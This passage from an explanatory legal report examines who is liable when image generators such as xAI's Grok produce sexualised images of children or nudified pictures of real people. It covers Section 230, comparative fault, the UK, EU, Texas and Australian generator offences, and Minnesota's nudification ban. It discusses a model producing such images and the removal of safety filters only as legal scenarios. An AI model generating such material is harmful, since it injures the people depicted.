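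Public authorities can also sue, without having to prove that a particular person was injured. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law. One operator settled in 2025, paying $100,000 and accepting a permanent injunction. California's attorney general has been investigating xAI since January 2026.

### xAI's suit against a user

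On 14 July 2026, a week after the Tennessee plaintiffs expanded their case, xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he used Grok to make CSAM in breach of its terms, and it seeks damages and a permanent injunction. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that xAI also relies on an indemnity clause that would require Harwood to cover its costs from lawsuits by his victims.

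xAI first has to prove that he agreed to the terms. In a separate privacy case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a California judge held in August that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user conspicuous enough notice to form a contract, as PPC Land reports. Other judges in the same district have enforced X's terms, and the result may depend on what Harwood's screen showed. Texas courts also require an indemnity clause to state specifically that it covers the company's own negligence. If xAI's clause does not, Harwood might owe nothing for the part of a judgment that reflects xAI's fault.

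Whatever the court decides, a contract between xAI and Harwood cannot take away his victims' rights. An indemnity also implies that the company may have to pay them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user alone is responsible. The victims may collect very little from a judgment against a man facing prison, so their chance of compensation could still depend on suing xAI.

The argument that the user is to blame has some force, because he knows that the photograph shows a child, decides to sexualise it and usually conceals what he is doing. Gizmodo quotes an X account that compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad", to which Musk replied that users who made illegal content would face the consequences. But Grok, unlike a pen, supplies a realistic body that the user could not have drawn, and xAI, unlike a pen maker, can check every request and result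 and refuse to produce the picture. The comparison suits an open-weight developer a little better, because it has no control over a model on somebody else's computer.

xAI's own figures can support either side. It says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. A jury could see a company working hard to stop criminals. It could also conclude that by then xAI knew criminal use was routine and should have changed the product.

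Several people can be liable for one injury, and a jury can divide the responsibility between them. Under a California law that voters approved in 1986, a negligent defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation for emotional distress. If a jury awarded a girl $1 million for distress and found the user 80% responsible and xAI 20%, xAI would owe her $200,000, and she would have to seek the rest from the user. A negligent company that blames the user is therefore more likely to reduce what it pays than to escape liability.

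## Whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its model's output

A jury can divide responsibility between xAI and a user only if Section 230 does not bar the victim's claim against xAI. Congress passed the law in 1996 so that websites could host other people's posts, and remove some of them, without being liable for the rest as a newspaper is for what it prints. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers the output of a generative model.

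### The three conditions

A company has to meet three conditions to use this defence:

- It provides an "interactive computer service", which roughly means one that gives many users access to a server. Websites qualify, and so do chatbots that run on a company's own machines.
- The claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker. Claims that it should have checked, blocked or removed somebody's post usually do.
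- The information came from another "information content provider".

Most of the argument over AI concerns the last condition. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the definition of an information content provider, which is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that is partly responsible for creating or developing a picture therefore has no immunity for it, even if someone else is also responsible.

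A separate provision, section 230(c)(2), protects companies that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) considers whether it might cover a model that rewrites other people's text to clean it up, and expects courts not to protect every generative model. The provision is little help to xAI because the victims complain that the company blocked too little.

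### Claims that Section 230 does not affect

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, including the CSAM and obscenity statutes, so it is no defense to a federal prosecution. State prosecutors, however, may enforce only state laws that are consistent with the section, so it could defeat a state charge against a company over a user's post.

Courts have generally limited this exception to prosecutions, so it does not help victims who sue under the federal criminal code. In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal court in Texas held that Section 230 barred a family's claim against Yahoo over a group that shared CSAM on its service, even though the claim relied on a child pornography statute.

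Congress added an exception to Section 230 for civil trafficking claims in 2018. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited it in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) to websites whose own conduct amounts to knowing trafficking. The exception may explain why the Tennessee plaintiffs included a trafficking claim that fits their facts badly. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but the Ninth Circuit applies it only to federal law, so it does not help the plaintiffs' California claim over the use of their likenesses.

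### Contributing to what makes the material illegal

Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. It made every user select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children from menus, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups sued it for discrimination.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful material if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site had no immunity for its menus or filtered listings, because it had built the discrimination into them. It kept its immunity for a blank comments box where users wrote what they liked. A company that loses immunity has to defend the claim on its merits but can still win, as Roommates.com did in 2012, when the court decided that housing law did not apply to the choice of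 a roommate.

The judges also gave an example, which was not part of their decision, of a site that edits users' messages. The site keeps its immunity if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because that edit creates the libel.

### Claims about design and reporting

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar parents from suing over the design of Snapchat's speed filter, the feature that Georgia's courts considered in *Maynard*. Their sons were two of three young men who died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree. One of the three had just opened the filter. The parents' claim treated Snap as the maker of a product, since Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted,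 and it concerned a feature that Snap had created itself.

Other plaintiffs have relied on this decision. Courthouse News reported that a California judge dismissed only some of the claims that social media companies had designed addictive apps for children. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims about the design of AI systems to survive more often than claims about publication.

For an image generator, though, relying on *Lemmon* still leaves the argument over whether xAI or the user made the picture. A duty to block illegal outputs looks like a duty to design a safe product if xAI made them, but like a duty to police other people's material if users did. Section 230 is less likely to bar a claim that xAI should have filtered its training data, because xAI could have done that before any user typed a request.

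The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Doe v. Twitter* (2025). Someone had tricked two 13-year-old boys into sending sexual images of themselves, and a video of them later appeared on Twitter. One boy and his mother reported it, but Twitter said it had found no violation and took the video down only after a federal agent intervened.

The court held that Section 230 barred claims over Twitter's failure to remove the video and over search features that allegedly spread CSAM. It allowed claims that Twitter's defective reporting system made CSAM too hard to report and that Twitter was slow to notify NCMEC once it knew about the video. Twitter could have met both duties without monitoring or removing any posts.

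Jane Doe 4 could use this decision to challenge xAI's allegedly incomplete report to NCMEC, even if a court treated Grok's images as her stepfather's content. But federal law requires a report and largely leaves its contents to the company, so it is harder to sue over an incomplete report than over a missing or late one.

### What courts have decided about generative AI

The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns fraudulent advertisements. Investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads, some of which falsely showed a well-known Wall Street analyst offering tips. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which generates text and images for advertisers. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an ad about 10% weekly returns, and it added unrequested promises about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck".

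In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to use Section 230 to dismiss the case against Meta. He wrote that the scammers supplied the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, highlights the judge's distinction between arranging information that users provide, which Section 230 allows, and creating information.

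The judge also rejected Meta's argument that it knew nothing about the ads because software had reviewed them. If other judges agree, xAI will find it harder to compare itself to the pharmacist who never looks at the photographs. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this part of the ruling superficial because the judge did not seriously examine when a machine's processing counts as knowledge.

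One trial judge decided *Bouck*, and he had to assume that the allegations were true. His decision does not bind other courts. In June he dismissed the case for a different reason. The plaintiffs had presented Meta as a co-author of the ads, which turned their claim into one for securities fraud, and federal law barred them from bringing that claim under state law.

Judges have protected companies that used algorithms or AI in other ways. On the day of the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted similar ads. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a California court held that X did not lose its immunity by moderating posts with generative AI.

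Other statements against immunity have less authority. Justice Gorsuch suggested during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that Section 230 might not cover generative AI, according to *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. The Supreme Court then resolved the case without interpreting the section. *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, by Marcus, quotes a senator reminding Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had said much the same on a podcast. Most academics agree, according to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024). In February 2026, Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended the immunity to a model's output.

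### A picture generated from text

The best argument for immunity is that a chatbot does nothing until someone asks, handles every request the same way and leaves the choice of an illegal subject to the user. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a similar argument. Dishonest locksmiths had given false locations, which Google's software turned into pins on a map. The court held that Google was still only passing on the locksmiths' information.

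But an image generator adds far more to a user's prompt than a map pin adds to an address. It turns a sentence into a face, a body and a pose, and the law bans the picture, not the sentence. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that courts may come to see the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Under the statute's definition, that would remove the company's immunity. Jess Miers, another legal scholar, told the magazine that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, which only Congress could provide.

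The argument for immunity is stronger if a model reproduces a training image almost exactly. Goldman reads *Bouck* as denying protection to new material rather than to verbatim copies of what others supplied. xAI could therefore argue that a reproduced abuse image came from whoever first posted it. The survivor suing over Grok's training data would answer that xAI chose the data and copied it for its own product, which is very different from hosting a post.

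### An edited photograph

A user who uploads a photograph contributes more of the result. He supplies the child's face and the instruction, and he may be the only person who knows the child's age. The company can compare its product to ordinary photo-editing software, whose developer nobody would call the author of its customers' pictures.

This comparison overlooks that the yearbook photograph is lawful and that the model adds the naked body that makes the picture illegal. The edit is much like deleting the word "not" from a user's message, although the judges in *Roommates.com* were imagining an editor who meant to change the message's meaning. Victims of morphed images therefore have a good argument against Section 230 immunity, even though the user contributed more than a typed sentence.

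The result should be different if the uploaded file is already CSAM and the software only sharpens or enlarges it. In that case the user supplied what makes the image illegal, so the company has a much stronger claim to immunity.

### A social network that displays the image

If someone makes an image elsewhere and posts it on X, Section 230 applies in the ordinary way. X Corp. has a strong defence, as Twitter did in *Doe*, to a claim that it should have removed the post sooner. The victim could still sue over a defective reporting system.

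Recommending the image to other users may change this. Crowell & Moring contrasts decisions from New York and California, which protect recommendation algorithms, with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok immunity in that case after its algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge", because the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. The suits against xAI in California would follow the Ninth Circuit's more protective rule.

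The @Grok account's public replies are a harder case. X Corp. could argue that xAI is a separate company and therefore "another" content provider, even though the two have the same parent. Courts usually treat affiliated companies as separate. The victims would have to show that X Corp. itself helped to develop the images, perhaps by adding the "Edit Image" button to other people's pictures. They could also sue xAI, which cannot claim that its own model's output is someone else's content merely because X displayed it. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, sees a similar complication when X spreads a fake video and users ask Grok whether it is real.

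### How xAI might use the defence

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects xAI from claims over Grok's images. The victims have prepared for xAI to claim that protection. In her complaint, which The Verge quotes, Ashley St. Clair calls material from Grok "xAI's own creation".

xAI has described it differently. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's complaint against the state's nudification ban refers to "images and videos that users create". The Attorney General used this to argue that Grok is only a tool and that xAI has no speech of its own to protect. An appeals court has since blocked the ban for now, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The state's argument is awkward for victims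 elsewhere, because xAI's claim to immunity is stronger if users are the creators. They are not bound by it, however, and a company that claims a picture as its own expression will struggle to tell another court that it was someone else's information.

Other AI companies have not relied on Section 230. OpenAI did not raise it when a radio host, Mark Walters, sued over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI did not raise it either when a family sued over its chatbot.

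If xAI raises the defence in California and loses, it will have to wait to appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a claim on Section 230 grounds. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and expensive cases that they should have won at the start. An early win on Section 230 could therefore give the victims suing xAI access to the company's internal records and put pressure on it to settle.

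### Developers of open-weight models

A developer that only publishes a model's weights may not meet any of the three conditions for Section 230 protection. When the model runs on a private laptop, the developer gives the user no access to a server. The claim concerns the model's design rather than the publication of a post, and the model is the developer's own work.

The developer could point out that the statute also covers some suppliers of software, including suppliers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit extended protection to a company whose antivirus program ran on customers' computers. But that program regularly fetched updates from the company's servers, whereas a downloaded model can run without connecting to its developer's servers.

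Stability AI may therefore have less protection under Section 230 than a social network, even though it has less control over what users make. Without that protection, it would have to rely on its arguments about causation and duty. A website that hosts models fits the statute better, since it runs a server and other people upload the files.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have removed the immunity from civil claims and state criminal charges involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Its wording was so broad that it could also have removed immunity from companies that use AI only to moderate posts, as X did in *Ryan*. Another senator blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a vote, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

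The STOP CSAM Act of 2025, which is not limited to AI, would let victims sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host or promote CSAM, and would deny those services a Section 230 defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the White House's 2026 framework for national AI legislation advises against letting states hold developers responsible for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". If Congress adopted that rule, a developer might avoid state negligence and product liability claims even where Section 230 doesn't protect it. That would depend largely on whether generating an image on the developer's own servers counts as the user's unlawful act alone.

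## Offences of making or supplying an image generator

Some legislatures have made it a crime to make, possess or offer certain image generators, even if nobody ever produces an image with them. Prosecutors don't have to connect the supplier to a user's crime, but they do have to prove that someone made or adapted the generator for producing CSAM. This requirement excludes most image models.

English law already covered some of this conduct. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who assists an offender can be guilty even if the offender never commits the crime, but the person assisting must have intended to help or believed that the crime would happen. Someone who builds an abuse model for their own use, or keeps one on a hard drive, isn't helping anybody, but the new British offence covers them too.

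### What Britain has banned

The offence began in the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) adds nearly identical offences to the law of England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland. It bans two kinds of conduct:

- making or adapting a "thing" for use for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation;
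- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator".

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. That covers an app, a file of model weights and a website that generates images on its own servers. Because the Act includes the word "facilitating", it should also cover the small add-on files that make an ordinary image model produce CSAM, although these cannot generate images on their own. It might also cover a set of captioned images assembled to train such a model.

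The images covered include photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that look like photographs. Pseudo-photographs need not show a real child, so British prosecutors avoid the difficulty that *Ashcroft* creates in the United States. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers tools for making "prohibited images", which are obscene pornographic pictures of children, including drawings and cartoons. The Scottish offence does not cover prohibited images, so a tool that makes only cartoons would fall outside it.

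### "Made or adapted"

English courts have long interpreted the phrase "made or adapted for use for" in weapons cases. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 bans carrying an offensive weapon in public, and defines one as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", or one that the carrier intends to use that way. In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is made for causing injury. Prosecutors must prove that a person carrying a kitchen knife intended to injure someone with it, because a kitchen knife can kill but is not made for causing injury.

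Parliament defined image generators in almost the same words as weapons but left out the part about the carrier's intention. A person who installs an ordinary image model and plans to make CSAM with it therefore does not possess a CSA image-generator, because nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. That person commits a crime only by making the images or attempting to. Courts need not follow the weapons cases exactly, but the comparison suggests that they will consider what a model is for as well as what it can do.

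Producing CSAM does not have to be the model's only or main purpose. The wording seems to cover a model fine-tuned to produce both lawful pornography and CSAM. Proving the purpose may be difficult, since model weights are only a long list of numbers. Prosecutors would probably rely on the training images, the file's name and description, sample pictures and the maker's messages.

### Knowledge and defences

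The Act does not use the word "knowingly". For someone who makes or adapts a generator, the purpose implies intent, because it is hard to make something for use in creating CSAM without meaning to. Someone who only possesses or supplies the generator may have had no part in choosing its purpose. They have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the generator was.

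This is much harsher on suppliers than American law, under which prosecutors must prove knowledge (*X-Citement Video*). A British supplier who had reason to suspect a file and didn't check it could be convicted. The defendant would normally have to prove his innocence on the balance of probabilities. But in *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords was willing to interpret a similar provision in a drugs statute as requiring the defendant only to raise the issue with some evidence, and a court might do the same here.

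A person who received the generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also protects people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, members of the intelligence agencies, and people working for or assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator, on online safety. The Act has no general defence for academic research, but the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes separate arrangements for authorised testing.

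The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, an offender who receives 12 months or more also goes on the sex offenders' register.

### Websites, companies and directors

A website does not commit the offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded if it did not know what the file was at the time and promptly removes it after finding out. This gives a model-sharing site more protection than an individual who passes on the same file, because grounds for suspicion alone do not make the site guilty. The exemption covers only information that users provide, so a company that runs its own generator cannot rely on it. Similar exemptions cover services that only transmit data or briefly store copies to speed up transmission.

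The Act contains a more serious offence for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It carries up to ten years in prison. It would clearly apply to the operators of a forum devoted to exchanging abuse models, even if users had uploaded all the files.

Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that companies as well as individuals can commit the generator offence. If a company commits it with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. A director who knew about the generator and let the business continue might therefore be guilty, but carelessness is not enough, so a director who never learned of it would not be. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that the same Act makes companies liable for any crime a senior manager commits within his actual or apparent authority. German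 courts, by contrast, can convict only individuals.

None of this was in force in late August 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026) lets British ministers set the starting date for England and Wales, the Department of Justice set it for Northern Ireland, and the Scottish government set it for Scotland, so the offence may begin at different times in different parts of the country. Once it is in force, someone who still has a generator downloaded years earlier could be guilty of possessing it.

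### The ban on nudification tools

Since 29 June 2026, it has been a separate offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating "purported intimate images", meaning fake ones, of a person (*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99*, 2026). The maximum sentence is three years. Merely possessing such a tool is not an offence. The offence was introduced partly because Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed an amendment on the subject, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026).

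Purpose is easier for prosecutors to prove here. A supplier is guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that it was supplying the tool for this use. The supplier of an app advertised with before-and-after pictures of undressed women could not escape liability by calling it a photo editor. The supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. Safeguards can therefore decide the case, whereas under the CSAM offence they are at most evidence of the tool's purpose.

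The definition of a purported intimate image comes from earlier offences, which *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes as concerning images of adults. The ban should still help children, because an app that undresses women will usually work on a photograph of a schoolgirl too. Prosecutors can now act against the app's operator without proving that he designed it for pictures of children. If he claimed that it was meant only for pictures of adults, he would be admitting most of the elements of the adult offence.

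The ban was not yet in force when Grok produced its images in December and January. If xAI offered the same features today, it could argue that a reasonable person sees Grok as a general assistant that also edits pictures. A prosecutor would point to the "Edit Image" button and to how quickly users began undressing people with it. If the court thought xAI was supplying a nudification tool, xAI would have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution, and it would struggle to defend blocking the edits on X while leaving them available in a separate app. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on the offence but does not bind the courts.

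### The European Union's directive

The European Union is replacing its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which sets minimum standards for national criminal law. The Commission proposed the new version in 2024. According to *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, a summary by the legislative tracker BILL, the proposal extended the definition of CSAM to deepfakes and other virtual images, created an offence of operating an online service that facilitates abuse, and introduced fines for companies based on their turnover. The summary lists no separate offence of making or supplying an AI system.

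The Council, which represents national governments, approved its negotiating position in December 2024 (Council of the EU, *Outcome of Proceedings*, 2024). The Parliament adopted its own in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*). The Parliament wanted criminal liability for systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse (Tar, *EU lawmakers push tougher rules on AI-driven child abuse*, 2025).

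Negotiators reached a deal on 22 June 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed it for criminalising the design, adaptation, distribution and supply of AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a list that does not include possession. The Commission's summary, reproduced in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, refers to AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" for that purpose. "Specifically" could cover models that "primarily" would not, since a court might find that the maker of a pornography model with a deliberate but minor capacity for CSAM had "specifically" adapted it to produce such material.

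The Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the deal on 4 November, according to BILL, but the full Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it. Each country must then write the offence into its own criminal code. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a directive cannot make anyone criminally liable by itself. Once Germany has added the offence to its code, its prosecutors could charge the maker of an abuse model without waiting for a user to commit the main offence.

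### Texas and Australia

Texas has a narrower rule. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing, or helping others produce, CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, not prison sentences. A developer with any genuine lawful purpose can argue that CSAM was not its sole aim, which makes liability much easier to avoid than under the British wording.

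Australia's federal criminal code makes it an offence to create, develop or maintain an electronic service intending that someone will use it for child abuse material, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The offence was not written with AI in mind. A website built to generate CSAM would fit it well, but a model that one offender copies to another's laptop is harder to call a service. In 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to deal with such tools directly.

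### Applying the test to three models

Suppose someone trains an open-weight image model on images of child abuse and shares the result on a private forum. Under British law, he commits the offence of adapting a thing for use for creating CSAM as soon as he finishes the training, even if he never shares the file and nobody runs it. Everyone who knowingly downloads it commits the possession offence. The company that released the original model commits neither offence, because it did not make the adapted version. The EU directive and the Texas law would also cover the person who adapted the model, although Texas would only fine him.

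A general adult-content model is harder to classify. Its developer made it to produce sexual images of adults, and its ability to produce CSAM as well does not change that purpose. A prosecutor would need evidence of a second purpose, such as images of children in the training data or advertising with hints of underage subjects. Without such evidence, the developer has probably not committed the British CSAM offence. He may still be guilty of supplying a nudification tool if the model can also undress real people in photographs.

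The offence probably does not cover a mainstream model with weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most to large AI companies. Its developer built it for advertising, illustration and entertainment. The developer may be certain that a few of the model's millions of users will make CSAM, and a prosecutor could try to rely on that certainty. In English murder law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain to result from what he did. But the generator offence concerns what the developer made the model for. Courts don't treat kitchen knives as made for causing injury, even though manufacturers know that somebody will eventually stab someone with one.

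A company could lose this protection by changing the model. If it learned that offenders were valuable customers and removed a filter to keep them, it would arguably have adapted the model for their use. Removing the same filter because it blocked too many lawful pictures would be reckless at worst, and the offence does not cover recklessness by the maker.

### Is the offence too narrow?

Before the Bill was published, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that ministers wanted to prosecute technology firms that enable the creation of CSAM, and to close a loophole that protected AI companies. That proposal sounded broader than the offence Parliament passed, which leaves much of the loophole open. Even xAI could answer a charge by showing that it had built Grok as a general chatbot. A specialised model may also depend on a mainstream one whose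 developer was careless in choosing training data.

The best reply is that prison is a poor penalty for carelessness that a regulator can correct. Without the purpose requirement, the offence could criminalise developers of ordinary image editors, because almost any capable editor can help someone make an illegal picture. Other laws can deal with weak safeguards. For example, the EU's AI Act now bans companies from marketing systems without reasonable measures to prevent CSAM, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This reply is convincing only if regulators enforce those laws, because otherwise a careless company faces neither prosecution nor a fine.

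### Is it too broad?

Researchers and open-source developers worry instead that the offences could cover their work. A scientist who downloads an abuse model to study how it works possesses a CSA image-generator and cannot plead ignorance. An engineer who retrains a model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed may have "adapted" it as the Act describes. A volunteer who maintains an archive of thousands of models could have "cause to suspect" that a few were made for abuse.

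The defence for preventing or detecting crime partly addresses this concern, because it is not limited to the police. A researcher who studies abuse models to help block them could use it, but she would have to prove her purpose after being charged with a serious sexual offence, and many universities would not let her take that risk. Formal authorisation is much safer for her. The archive has better protection if it only stores other people's uploads, because it then needs to act only when it knows what a file is.

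The purpose test poses less risk to open-source developers. The European Parliament's lead negotiator wrote in The Parliament Magazine's *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* that the directive does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI and instead "targets intent and design". His assurance does not bind a court, but both the British wording and the published descriptions of the EU deal support it. Releasing a general model's weights does not make it an abuse tool, even if the developer expects some people to misuse it. Someone who publishes a modified version with its safety filters removed faces more risk. If he removed them to allow lawful adult images, he has not adapted the model for CSAM, but he may have to convince a jury that this was his purpose.

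## Liability without proof of fault: Minnesota's law and the First Amendment

Under Minnesota's HF 1606, a company can be liable for an image its software produces even if it built the software for innocent purposes and never knew about the image. The state and victims therefore don't have to prove what the company knew or intended, but this may make the law unconstitutional. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026, and a federal appeals court has halted enforcement while xAI appeals. First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that the appeal may settle what state of mind must be proven to hold AI companies liable.

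### What the law bans

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing a user to access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service. It does not penalise the user who asks for the picture.

Under Minnesota's law, software nudifies an image of an identifiable person if the altered version shows an intimate part that the original did not and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. The person's age and consent are irrelevant, so the law protects adults as well as children, but it also applies when an adult uses an app to undress a photograph of herself.

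This definition covers most morphed images made from ordinary photographs of children, including nude pictures that may not qualify as "sexually explicit conduct" under federal law. It doesn't cover wholly synthetic images. It also doesn't seem to cover software that alters a photograph in which the child is already naked, since the software reveals nothing that the original did not.

An "intimate part" means the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The legislature took this list from the state's sexual assault statute, where it helps define unwanted touching. In a law about pictures, "inner thigh" could cover an image of a man whom the software has put in swimming trunks. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), the Senate companion bill,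 instead used the definition in the state's deepfake law, which covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipple. Keeping that definition would have deprived xAI of one of its better arguments.

The only real exception is for services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgement in controlling the output. It protects the makers of traditional photo-editing software, but not the makers of a chatbot that makes a nude image of someone in response to a typed sentence. Installing an open-weight model can take skill too, but the exception concerns skill in shaping the picture, so it probably doesn't protect the developer if the installed model responds to the same simple request.

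Under Minnesota's law, taking reasonable care is not a defence. If a company's filters stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts, it can still be liable for the one that succeeds. England's nudification ban, by contrast, has an "all reasonable steps" defence. A Minnesota court might soften the rule by holding that a company does not "allow" something it tried hard to prevent. But the separate ban on nudifying an image for a user doesn't contain the word "allow", and a hosted model arguably does nudify images for its users.

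### How the penalties add up

Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Suppose a schoolboy downloads an app, opens it on three days and makes ten nude pictures of classmates. If a court counts one download, three accesses and ten uses, the maximum for the 14 violations is $7 million. If it counts only the pictures, the maximum is $5 million. For a thousand pictures, the maximum would be $500 million even if the court counted only the pictures. A court could impose much less, but a company can't rely on that when deciding what its software should do.

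Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental suffering, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law does not affect Section 230, so a company could still use that defence if a court decided that the user, not the model, had created the picture.

### *xAI v. Ellison*

The bill passed the Minnesota House by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0. In a hearing, one woman told legislators that a friend of more than 20 years had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. The governor signed the bill on 7 May 2026, to take effect on 1 August.

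xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that a company that waits nearly three months to sue does not appear to face immediate harm.

The law took effect the next day. On 4 September Frank also refused to block it for the duration of the lawsuit. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and again criticised xAI's delay, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether xAI's constitutional arguments were likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day. By then it had changed Grok in Minnesota, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’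 Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, halted enforcement during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider whether an appeal is likely to succeed before granting such an order, so the order is a modest sign that they took xAI's case seriously.

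The order may also leave Ellison free to enforce the law against other companies, and victims free to sue xAI, because xAI asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself and Ellison is the only defendant. The state has asked Frank to dismiss the case, but that request is on hold. The appeal was still undecided in early November.

### Whether the picture or the tool is speech

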